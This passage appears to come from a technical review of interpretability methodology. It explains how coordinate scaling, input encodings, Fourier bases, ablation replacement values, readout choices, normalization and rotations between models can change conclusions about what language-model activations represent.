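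Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence because random directions are also nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. At LLaMA-2's width of 4,096, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* critiques this work and a follow-up, and found the reported perpendicularity practically everywhere, even where the theory doesn't predict it. Yao and colleagues cite the same objection from Golechha and colleagues, who add that whitening can itself produce perpendicular directions. A convincing test therefore has to compare separable concepts with related ones, or with random sets of words under the same whitening.

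Later work builds on the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses it to place contexts and tokens in one shared space. But Park and colleagues derived it only for the vectors that produce the output probabilities, and they leave its use in intermediate layers, where most interpretability research takes place, to future work.

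### Dimension counts when one direction dominates

Outlier coordinates make the choice of scale matter for dimension counts too. A common count is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Four components with equal variance give a ratio of 4. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06, because almost all the variance lies along one component. Rotating the stream or multiplying it by a constant does not change the ratio, but stretching one axis does.

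Reblitz-Richardson measured it on the tokens that carry a request's content, before and after standardizing each coordinate.

| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | PR before | PR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

On the raw activations, Qwen seems to use one dimension and OLMo-3 more than 40. After standardization, all three models use dozens. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low raw values to a single coordinate, but the numbers don't quite support that. A ratio of 1.0 means one direction holds at least 95 percent of the variance, and a ratio of 1.5 means at least 64 percent. Coordinates holding 59 and 32 percent of the variance can't produce these ratios alone. The leading directions must involve several coordinates that vary together, unless the two measurements used different samples.

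The rise after standardization also depends on the model's axes. Consider a copy of Qwen that computes the same function but whose stream is rotated so that every coordinate has the same variance. Standardizing would divide all of the copy's coordinates by the same number, so the ratio would stay at 1.0. The value of 39 therefore describes Qwen in its trained coordinates and is not a rotation-invariant count of the dimensions the model uses.

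Some low ratios are not caused by outliers. At the control token just before the model's reply, where Reblitz-Richardson studies the decision to refuse, the raw ratio ranged from 8.6 to 14.7 in four models, and standardization raised the range only to 12.8 to 20.3.

### A random baseline close to its ceiling

Researchers often judge an overlap by comparing it with the overlap for random directions. Reblitz-Richardson's program used this comparison to test whether directions such as refusal lie within a three-dimensional "moral subspace" built from the model's responses to moral content. The program drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations and measured how much of each lay in the subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1. It counted a direction as unusual only if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the random scores.

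The random-draw baseline was 0.92 in Qwen and 0.36 in Llama. When nearly all the variance lies along one direction, nearly every random draw points along it, and the subspace also had a component in that direction. Almost no real direction could exceed a baseline as high as Qwen's, so failing to exceed it means little. A similar baseline for the cosine between two directions was 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo-3.

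Reblitz-Richardson tried two repairs. One standardizes every coordinate, leaving out the first-token outliers, and the other deletes every coordinate that accounts for more than 5 percent of the variance. The two repairs led to opposite conclusions about whether refusal overlaps with the moral subspace.

| Repair | Overlap of refusal | Overlap of control directions | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
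| Standardizing | 0.20 | 0.10 | Refusal overlaps more than the controls |
| Deleting large coordinates | 0.21 | 0.45 to 0.55 | Refusal overlaps less than the controls |

The refusal score hardly differs between the repairs, but the control directions' scores do, and this reverses the conclusion. The same disagreement appeared in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson does not choose between the repairs and recommends measuring at a different token or with a different prompt format, where no single coordinate dominates. Standardization also removes real differences in how strongly a model uses its directions, so it isn't a neutral default. In OLMo-3, which has no dominant coordinate, the conclusion was the same with and without standardization.

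A narrow space can make this kind of test uninformative even without outliers. At OLMo-3's control token, the baseline for random directions was 0.557, but known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47 when Reblitz-Richardson measured each one against a subspace built without it. The test therefore can't show that another direction is unrelated to morality. With 14.7 effective dimensions, any three-dimensional subspace contains about a fifth of a typical direction's squared length, which gives an overlap of √(3/14.7), or 0.45, by chance. Standardization lowered the baseline only to 0.52.

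The test can still be valid when the participation ratio is low. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was about 9, but the known directions scored 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48. Checking directions with a known answer is therefore more reliable than applying a cutoff to the ratio. All this evidence comes from one research program, which observed each problem in only one or two models.

### Comparing lengths at different depths

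Activation vectors usually get longer as they pass through a model's layers, and researchers compare their lengths to judge where the model does most of its computation. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, argues that the model's input-output function doesn't determine this growth. Suppose the model normalizes the residual stream before each block reads it and again before the unembedding. We can double the whole stream at layer 20, including the part that bypasses the block, and double everything that later blocks write. Each normalization removes the factor of two, so the output is the same. If the stream's length was 50 at layer 10 and 200 at layer 30, the ratio rises from 4 to 8. The same method works with any positive factor at each layer.

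Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. No logit changed by more than 0.000014. The check needed 32-bit arithmetic because rounding in the 16-bit format bfloat16 caused a drift of about 3 percent.

The argument depends on a slight change in architecture. The rescaled network computes the same function, but it needs a multiplier on the part of the stream that bypasses a block, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. An ordinary transformer allows only one scaling factor for the whole stream, which leaves the ratios of norms between layers unchanged. Comparing norms across depths therefore passes every test in the symmetry table but fails Mazaheri's. A researcher can still describe how the norms of a particular checkpoint grow, but the growth alone doesn't show that later layers matter more.

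Rescaling does not change the size of a block's write relative to the residual stream, because both are multiplied by the same factor. Relative size is therefore safer than absolute size for measuring how much each block alters the stream.

Several methods called lenses translate an intermediate activation into token predictions. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix J, the average rate at which the final activation responds to changes at that layer. The tuned lens uses a learned linear map plus a constant bias.

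| Quantity | Effect of doubling the stream from layer 20 |
|---|---|
| Length of an activation at layer 30 | Doubles |
| Cosine between two activations at layer 30 | Same |
| Participation ratio at layer 30 | Same |
| Logit-lens predictions at layer 30 | Same |
| Size of J at layer 19 | Doubles |
| Jacobian-lens predictions at layer 19 | Same |
| Tuned-lens predictions at layer 30 | Change unless someone refits the lens |

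Doubling the activation doesn't change the logit lens's predictions, because normalization removes the factor of two. For the Jacobian lens, rescaling may make J larger or smaller, but the product of J and the activation changes only by a constant factor, which normalization also removes. Mazaheri therefore uses this lens's predictions but draws no conclusions from the size of J. A tuned lens's predictions do change, because its bias stays the same when the activation doubles and so becomes smaller relative to the activation.

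Rescaling also affects steering strength. A steering vector of fixed length added at layer 30 would change the stream, relative to the stream's size, half as much in the rescaled network as in the original. Yao and colleagues note that Contrastive Activation Addition, a common steering method, equalizes the lengths of its vectors across behaviours but not across layers. The same multiplier can therefore produce a stronger intervention at one layer than at another.

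Reblitz-Richardson found such an error in one of his earlier papers. The paper had reported that a fragility score differed by a factor of 7 to 15 between early and late layers. After he divided the activations at each layer by their root mean square, the factor fell to about 2, and he does not claim that the remaining difference is real. A reported decline in the score during training, from 18.3 to 4.7, also disappeared.

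### What similarity measures throw away

Two models may have different widths and unrelated coordinates, so one can't compare their activation vectors directly. Similarity measures instead compare how the models respond to the same inputs. Let X and Y hold the models' activations, with one row per input and the column means subtracted.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's coordinates and the weighted sum of Y's coordinates that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures the extent to which the same pairs of inputs have large inner products in both models. Its value is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible.

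| Measure | Changes that don't affect it | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either model's activations | Axes, angles, lengths and how much each direction varies |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, and one scale factor per model | Axes and overall scale |
| Procrustes distance | Rotations | Axes only |

For example, the first model's activations on four inputs could be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second model's activations could be a changed copy of these.

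| Second model's activations | Average CCA correlation | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All coordinates times ten | 1 | 1 | 25.5 |
| First coordinate times ten | 1 | 0.71 | 18 |

Two models can therefore have a CCA correlation of 1 even if the directions that dominate their activations differ greatly. CKA detects this difference, but outliers can dominate its value. If one direction holds 95 percent of the variance in both models, as in Qwen's raw activations, CKA depends almost entirely on whether activations along that direction vary with the inputs in the same way. Researchers sometimes rescale both sets of activations before computing the Procrustes distance, which makes it ignore overall scale as well.

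Preprocessing can also remove an invariance. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, first discards the principal components with the least variance. Yao and colleagues note that stretching an axis can change which components it discards, so SVCCA, unlike CCA, isn't invariant to every invertible map.

CCA can't distinguish models when there are too few inputs, because it is invariant to invertible maps. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues (2019) for models at least as wide as the number of inputs. If the activations of different inputs are linearly independent, an invertible map can turn any such set of activations into any other, so a measure invariant to all such maps must give every pair of models the same score. With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, a perfect score would not be evidence that two models are alike.

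Whether a general claim is true can depend on the similarity measure. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that different models converge on similar representations of the world. Yao and colleagues argue that this is nearly trivial if any linear map between representations is allowed and there are few inputs, and implausible if the models must agree on absolute distances. Existing tests mostly use measures that ignore rotation and overall scale, so their results support convergence only up to those changes.

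Even a measure with a suitable invariance may not capture what a model uses. Karasan cites Hayne and colleagues (2024), who found that common similarity measures can reflect what a linear probe could read from the activations more closely than what the network itself uses.

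## Transforms, encodings and reference points chosen by the analyst

An analyst must also choose how to code a component's states as numbers, which functions to expand them in, what to replace a removed component with, and which output to read. These choices can't be derived from the architecture's symmetries, and they can determine whether two components seem to interact or whether a component seems to help.

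### Logical AND in four encodings

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. If a and b are 1 for true and 0 for false, the output is ab. This formula has an interaction term with coefficient 1 and no main effects, which are terms that depend on one input alone. Now code true as +1 and false as −1, and call the inputs s and t. Since a = (1 + s)/2 and b = (1 + t)/2,

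ab = (1 + s)(1 + t)/4 = 1/4 + s/4 + t/4 + st/4.

| Encoding of each input | Constant | Main effect of each input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1, false 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True +1, false −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| True −1, false +1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| True 0, false 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If two conditions are encoded as 0 or 1, with values a and b, AND is the product ab and looks like a pure interaction. If they are encoded as +1 or −1, with values s and t, AND also has main effects as large as the interaction, and the sign of those main effects depends on which value stands for true. Exclusive or, which is true when exactly one condition holds, is a + b − 2ab in the 0/1 encoding and 1/2 − st/2 in the ±1 encoding, so it looks like a pure interaction only with +1 and −1.

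The coefficients differ because they measure different quantities. In the first encoding, the main effect of a is the effect of switching a on while b is off. In the second, it is half the effect of switching a on, averaged over both states of b.

The encoding doesn't change how well an additive model fits. Since s is 2a − 1, any weighted sum of a and b plus a constant is also a weighted sum of s and t plus a constant. If the two conditions are independent and each holds with probability p, the best additive model explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance of AND in all four encodings, which is two thirds when p is one half. Changing the encoding also can't make the interaction coefficient zero.

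The same arithmetic applies to ablation, where 1 can stand for "removed" or "intact". *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) measured two groups of heads in GPT-2-small on the task of identifying which of two people receives something. Three primary heads write the correct name, and two negative heads suppress names copied by earlier heads. Removing the primary heads lowered the correct name's lead by 0.304 logits, removing the negative heads raised it by 2.270, and removing both groups raised it by 0.136.

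The negative heads have more than seven times the effect of the primary heads when measured from the intact model. The ranking reverses when the same three numbers are measured from the model with both groups removed. Restoring the primary heads to that model raises the lead by 2.134, while restoring the negative heads lowers it by 0.440. The size of the interaction is 1.830 from either starting point.

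### One conjunction in two bases

An analyst can make AND additive by adding a coordinate for its result, but not by recoding its inputs. Erramilli demonstrated this with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the researcher knows what the model computes and where it stores each variable. Two of the programs detected an A followed by a B in sequences of the letters A, B and C.

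Erramilli described each model in two bases. The first contained all the compiler's variables, including a coordinate for "A followed by B", and an additive model in this basis fitted the detector perfectly. The second contained only the labels of the current and previous letters. With these labels, an additive model explained about half of the detector's variance, and adding products of pairs of labels raised this to 100 percent. The fraction explained by the additive model depends on the data as well as the program. If all three letters are equally common, p is 1/3 and the formula above gives exactly one half.

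Erramilli also tested whether the output depends on the detector's coordinates by erasing them just before the output and writing back a reconstruction made from the letter labels. The additive reconstruction restored only about 55 percent of the output's variance, while the one with pair products restored all of it. In one program, the additive reconstruction had matched 93 percent of the variance in the detector's own coordinates, but it fit the common case, where the pattern is absent, and missed the rare case that affects the output.

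Whether two features appear to interact can depend on the basis, so a claim that they interact has to specify it. In a language model, the basis may come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. If the autoencoder has learned a direction for the conjunction of two features, the computation can look additive. The same computation can look like an interaction under a smaller autoencoder that has learned directions only for the individual features.

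### Fourier analysis of modular addition

The choice of basis was central to a result by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2, and worked out its algorithm. Any function of a whole number a from 0 to 112 is a weighted sum of a constant and 56 pairs of waves, cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), where k is the frequency. In this basis, the model's embedding matrix has sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the model mainly use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

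For each of these frequencies k, the model places the inputs a and b on a circle and combines them into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. It then adds a term proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) to the logit of each candidate answer c. The sum of these terms over the five frequencies is largest when c is the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies worsened the model's performance, while deleting everything except the five frequencies and the constant lowered its loss by 70 percent. These tests keep or delete both waves of a frequency together, so their results don't depend on the choice of axes within each pair, unlike several other descriptions of the model.

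**Normalization.** Over the 113 numbers, the constant function has a squared length of 113 and each wave has a squared length of 56.5. A function with a mean of 1 and a single wave of amplitude 1 therefore has coefficients of 1 and 1 if they record amplitudes, 10.6 and 7.5 if every basis function has length 1, and 113 and 56.5 in the unscaled transform that much software computes by default. The ratio of the constant's coefficient to the wave's is 1, 1.41 or 2, respectively. Nanda and colleagues track sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all components are equal and close to 1 when a few dominate. The Gini coefficient stays the same if every component is multiplied by the same number, but it changes if the constant is rescaled relative to the waves, unless the analyst leaves the constant out.

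**Real and complex form.** A cosine of frequency k is the average of two complex waves, with frequencies k and −k, so one real component becomes two complex ones. Campbell, Del Debbio and Wallden (2026) keep both frequencies in *Circuit Harmonic Matrices*, a study of trainable quantum circuits. They note that the two coefficients aren't independent, because a real output forces them to be complex conjugates.

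The complex form can be the sparser one for functions of both inputs. Nanda and colleagues found 20 significant components in the logits, four for each of five frequencies, where each component is a product of a wave in a and a wave in b. If the logits depend on the inputs only through a + b, the complex form needs two components per frequency, or 10 in total.

Changing the basis doesn't change a matrix's rank. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits has a rank of about 10 in both the original and Fourier bases, with two directions per frequency, a cosine and a sine. An analyst who treats each pair as a single complex number would report five dimensions.

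**Phase origin.** If we add 5 to every input label and 10 to every output label, modulo 113, the task is still modular addition. However, a neuron that was a pure cosine of the input label becomes a mixture of a cosine and a sine, so it has two nonzero Fourier coefficients instead of one. The square root of the sum of their squares doesn't change, so it is safer to count or rank than the individual coefficients.

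The Fourier Coefficient Ratio in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) is low when the weights are mostly cosine or mostly sine. For addition, the ratio depends on which number is labeled 0. The paper finds the ratio informative mainly for multiplication, where the origin isn't arbitrary because anything times zero is zero.

Even the list of frequencies depends on the labels. Doubling every label modulo 113 preserves addition but turns frequency 14 into frequency 7. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that random initialization also determines which frequencies a two-layer network adopts. The number of frequencies is more meaningful because relabelling can't change it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work that found a real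 difference between models, with one-layer MLPs using every available frequency and one-layer transformers using far fewer.

### Reversing the sine axis

The sign of the sine wave determines which direction around a circle counts as forwards. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) had to fix this sign in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, which examines how closely the model from Nanda and colleagues follows exact multiplication of complex numbers. For each key frequency, the embedding's cosine and sine directions are the axes of an input plane, and the matching waves in the MLP's contribution to the logits are the axes of an output plane.

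The researchers held one of the two inputs fixed, varied the other slightly, and computed the two-by-two matrix J of derivatives from the input plane to the output plane. Exact complex multiplication only rotates and scales, so a small circle stays a circle and an anticlockwise loop stays anticlockwise. In the trained model, small circles usually become ellipses, and where the determinant of J is negative, anticlockwise loops become clockwise.

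The study summarizes each point with the Beltrami coefficient μ. Its magnitude is 0 where circles stay circles, below 1 where loops keep their direction, and above 1 where they reverse it. At frequency 14, loops kept their direction at 240 of the 256 sampled points (93.8 percent).

Suppose an analyst reverses the sine axis of the input plane and leaves the output plane alone. This multiplies J by the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, which has determinant −1, so the determinant of J changes sign at every point. The sampled points are evenly spaced around circles, and the reflection maps them onto each other, so the analyst still samples the same 256 points. The map now reverses direction at the 240 points where it used to preserve it, and preserves direction only at the other 16, or 6.2 percent of the sample.

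This figure is derived from the published numbers; the study did not measure it. It assumes that the determinant is nonzero at all 16 points. Fuentes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reversing the output's sine axis, which also turns the magnitude of μ into its reciprocal.

| Frequency 14 | Published convention | Input sine reversed | Both sines reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points where loops keep their direction | 93.8% | 6.2% | 93.8% |
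| Median magnitude of μ | 0.35 | About 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Median ratio of the ellipse's long axis to its short axis | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

Reversing both the input and output axes has no effect because the two sign changes cancel, so only their relative sign matters. Fuentes and colleagues choose the signs so that the known algorithm multiplies the two inputs, not their mirror images. This is a good reason to treat 93.8 percent as the correct figure for the five key frequencies.

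They also measured frequency 31, which the model hardly uses and for which no known computation fixes the sign. Under their convention, loops reverse at every sampled point and the median magnitude of μ is 1.219. Under the opposite convention, loops keep their direction at every sampled point and the median is about 0.820. Under either convention, all the sampled points behave the same way, and the study reports this uniformity as its geometric finding.

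### Shifting the zero point of the input

Researchers had already encountered the problem of arbitrary reference points in image classifiers. Saliency methods assign each pixel a share of the credit for a prediction. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. To cancel the input shift m, they replaced each first-layer neuron's bias b with b − w·m, where w is the neuron's incoming weights. The two networks differ only in their first-layer biases and make the same predictions.

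Suppose two networks give the same output for every image, but the first encodes black as 0 and white as 1, while the second encodes black as −1 and white as 0. Their gradients are the same, but gradient times input is not. If the gradient at a pixel is 3, a white pixel scores 3 in the first network and 0 in the second, while a black pixel scores 0 and −3. Gradient times activation stays the same when residual coordinates change sign or paired weights change scale, because the changes in the gradient and the activation cancel. Shifting the zero point changes the input but not the gradient, so the product changes.

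Integrated gradients, another saliency method, multiplies the difference between the image and a reference image by the average gradient along the straight line between them. With an all-black reference, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, the two networks gave the same maps because the reference shifted along with the images. The maps differed when the reference was all zeros, since zero is black in one network's inputs and white in the other's.

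An all-black reference isn't always reliable either. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the saliency maps for every reference they tried with integrated gradients. Only a method that derives its reference from the covariance of the data was unaffected. Analysts can still use a reference point, but they have to say what it represents and check that it shifts when the inputs do.

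### What replaces a removed component

Removing a component from a language model also requires a reference point, because something has to replace the component's output. The usual replacements are zero, the component's average output over a dataset, and its output on another input, which is called resampling. *How to use and interpret activation patching* considers the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. It generally recommends patching from a chosen second prompt, which tends to keep the model closer to its normal activations. However, this method finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden can't reveal a component that detects that the answer is a country, since both answers are countries.

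Zero can also be a state the model never enters. One of Erramilli's Tracr programs stored its detector as two coordinates, one for true and one for false. Setting both to zero gave an R² of −0.51, which is worse than always guessing the average. Erramilli attributes this to the impossible input, not to anything the detector does.

The choice of replacement value can even change the sign of an effect. When Erramilli replaced the primary heads' outputs with their averages, the correct name's lead fell by 0.304. Setting the same outputs to zero raised the lead by about 0.115, judging from the paper's figures. That small increase may be noise, so the difference between the two results is more informative. The interactions between head groups were more stable, and the three pairs Erramilli tested kept the same order under both replacements.

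The result of zeroing a head's output also depends on whether the value biases have been folded. Replacing the output with an average or a resampled value avoids this problem, because the replacement contains the same constant from the biases as the original output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Let m be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ the partner's activation minus the activation on the current statement. Fixing the neuron at v gives a dose of

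λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the activation it has on the other statement in the pair. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a dose of −1 changes its activation on the true statement from 6 to 2.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
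|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Average of a balanced dataset | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average when three quarters of statements are true | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampled from a true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Resampled from a false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Removing the neuron by setting it to zero doubles its usual signal on the false statement and moves it past the partner's value on the true one. In this example, resampling from a balanced set is equally likely to leave the signal unchanged or swap it completely. Using the average is better, but it is neutral only when the dataset is balanced and its average lies near the midpoint of each pair. Even with averages, Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude for pairs with a small difference between true and false.

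Ahmad and colleagues studied self-repair, in which later components seem to compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. They examined 81 later neurons and other directions across four language models. The contributions of 68 changed approximately linearly with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the earlier component's signal. They conclude that the compensation is mostly the release of opposition already present in the intact model. If so, two studies that use different replacements for the same component can report different amounts of self-repair.

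Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. But the contributions level off beyond a dose of −1, so the lines can't predict them at the large doses that zero ablation often gives. Most of the evidence also comes from a single true-or-false task. The straight-line law is therefore less secure than the argument that ablations give uncontrolled doses, which depends only on the formula for λ.

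### Readouts that can disagree

After an intervention, the analyst must choose which output to compare. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2, a particular wrong answer has 1, and a third token has 0. One component adds 1, 0 and 4 to these logits, respectively, and another adds 5 to each.

| Change in | Component adding 1, 0 and 4 | Component adding 5 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct logit | +1 | +5 |
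| Correct logit minus the average logit | −0.67 | 0 |
| Correct logit minus the wrong answer's logit | +1 | 0 |
| Log probability of the correct token | −0.94 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct token | −0.41 | 0 |

The component that adds 1, 0 and 4 raises the correct logit but lowers the correct token's probability from 0.67 to 0.26, because it raises the third token's logit more. The logit difference doesn't reflect this drop because it leaves out the third token. The component that adds 5 to every logit changes the correct logit most but leaves the prediction unchanged. Raw logits therefore include a shared offset that doesn't affect the softmax, and centring the unembedding removes it.

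Logit differences are useful because components' contributions to them add up, provided that the final normalization stays fixed. Ahmad and colleagues therefore use the difference between the average logit of several spellings of "true" and that of several spellings of "false". They use averages because some models have more single-token spellings of one word than of the other, so adding a constant to every logit would change a difference of sums.

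Probabilities show what the model is likely to output, but they compress effects near 0 and 1. Raising the correct token's logit by 2, with the others fixed, raises a probability of 30 percent to 76 percent, but a probability of 0.2 percent to only 1.5 percent. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can overlook components that work against the correct answer. If the correct token starts at 1 percent, a harmful component can lower its probability by at most one percentage point, however much it lowers the logit.

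The same paper compared the readouts on factual recall in GPT-2 XL by patching MLP outputs at each token. It used a ratio to measure how strongly the last token of the subject stood out. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With another, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so the token stood out when measured by probability but not by logit difference.

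Accuracy is an even coarser measure. In the experiments of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the correct name led the wrong one by 3.5 logits on average, making it about 33 times as probable. A patch that cut this lead to 1 would remove 71 percent of it without changing which name was more probable. The paper therefore prefers the fractional drop in the logit difference to the share of answers that change.

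### When normalization looks like a changed component

The final normalization divides the residual stream by its root mean square, so removing one component can change the apparent effect of all the others. Suppose component A writes (0, 4), component B writes (3, 0), and the correct token's logit equals the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The stream is (3, 4), with a root mean square of 3.54, and B contributes 3/3.54 = 0.85. Without A, the stream is (3, 0), with a root mean square of 2.12, and B contributes 1.41. This 67 percent increase looks like B compensating for the loss of A, although B's output is the same.

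If ρ is the stream's root mean square, the contribution of every unchanged component is multiplied by the factor

g = ρ before the intervention / ρ after it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether normalization could explain their results. If nothing else changed, normalization would multiply a component's original effect E by a positive factor g, changing it by (g − 1)E. Normalization alone could therefore never turn a harmful component into a helpful one.

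They measured g in three of their models, on 50 pairs of statements each, and it ranged from 0.89 to 1.16. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron lowered the correct answer's lead by 1.42 on true statements before the intervention and raised it by 1.22 after the strongest one, a change of +2.64. With g at 0.926, normalization alone would have produced a change of +0.105. Across the 12 cases they tabulated, normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change, and in half of them its predicted effect was in the opposite direction to the observed change.

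This result doesn't apply to ordinary ablation. Ahmad and colleagues swapped or exaggerated a neuron's signal, which can lengthen the stream, whereas deleting a large write usually shortens it. They note that earlier work attributed part of self-repair after deletion to normalization. For deletion, they recommend dividing by the root mean square from the intact run, called a frozen denominator. In the example, B then contributes 0.85 both times.

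Freezing the denominator isolates changes in what the components write, but the model's actual output is the unfrozen result. In an RMSNorm model, changing only the final denominator multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token ranks first. If a logit difference grows after an ablation but shrinks back when the denominator is frozen, the growth came from this rescaling. Freezing only the final normalization doesn't control the earlier ones, which can rescale what later blocks read and so change what they write.

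## Comparing features and interventions across models

Researchers often want to apply what they have learned about one model to another, for instance by steering a new checkpoint with an old steering vector. The vector is a list of numbers in the first model's coordinates, so it has no definite meaning in the second model without a map between the two sets of coordinates.

Suppose model A's activations on two tokens are (4, 0) and (0, 1), and model B's activations on the same tokens are (0, 4) and (−1, 0). B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees. In A, the steering vector (1, 0) pushes activations towards the first token's direction. Its counterpart in B is (0, 1). Copying (1, 0) into B would instead push activations away from the second token's direction.

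Sweeney proves that the models' behaviour alone isn't enough to determine the map between their coordinates. Relabelling B's coordinates changes the correct map but not what B computes, so a procedure that uses only behaviour must return the same map before and after. Finding the correct map therefore requires activations, weights or knowledge of how the two models are related.

Converting steering vectors from one model to another requires a different map from converting probes, just as the two scale differently when activations are rescaled. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits one linear map from model A's activations to model B's and another from B's to A's. The first map converts A's steering vectors for use in B, and the transpose of the second converts A's probes. The two rules give the same vector if the maps are a rotation and its inverse.

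### Fitting a rotation

The standard way to fit a rotation is orthogonal Procrustes, which the Procrustes distance also uses. If A and B hold the two models' centred activations on the same text, with one row per token, it finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖BR − A‖. Setting every singular value to 1 in the singular value decomposition of BᵀA gives R.

In the example above, without centring, BᵀA has rows (0, −1) and (16, 0), with singular values 16 and 1. Setting both singular values to 1 gives the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which turns B's activations exactly into A's. The singular values also show how much each direction influences the fit. The first token's activation is four times as long as the second's, so its direction has 16 times the influence.

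*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths, paired examples and a relationship that preserves distances as the method's requirements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) handles unequal widths by rotating only within a subspace that the fit matches between the models.

### Moving an autoencoder between training seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) tested whether a rotation is enough to transfer a sparse autoencoder from one model to another. The encoder computes each feature's activation, and the decoder uses these values to weight the learned directions. If the autoencoder works on the second model, it should reconstruct that model's activations too. Explained variance measures how well it does so. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative values are worse.

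McCann's first model was a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters that reads sequences of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. Its five versions, trained from different random seeds, shared the same input and output weights. The second was Pythia-70m, a small language model with nine public versions, also trained from different seeds. For each pair of versions of the same model and each place in the network, McCann fitted one rotation on a single batch of text.

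| Measurement | Toy models | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activations without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activations after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Five more toy models that shared no weights gave similar results. Their explained variance started between −1.53 and −0.58 and rose to between 0.965 and 0.987.

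The first two rows show that copying an autoencoder between seeds fails and that a rotation repairs the reconstruction, but they are weaker evidence that the seeds have the same features. When McCann gave the toy autoencoder random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A high score therefore shows mainly that the variance lies in the directions the autoencoder learned to reconstruct. The last two rows are a better test of the features because they measure whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both seeds. By that test, the rotation helps a great deal, but many features still do not match. In Pythia, between 15 and 51 percent of features reached a correlation above 0.5, depending on the site.

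### Why decoder cosines missed the failure

Researchers usually compare two autoencoders by pairing their decoder directions and taking the cosine of each pair. McCann's Pythia autoencoders had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which would normally count as strong evidence of shared features, but they failed on each other's models. McCann's explanation is that the cosine tests only the decoder, while the encoder reads from rotated coordinates.

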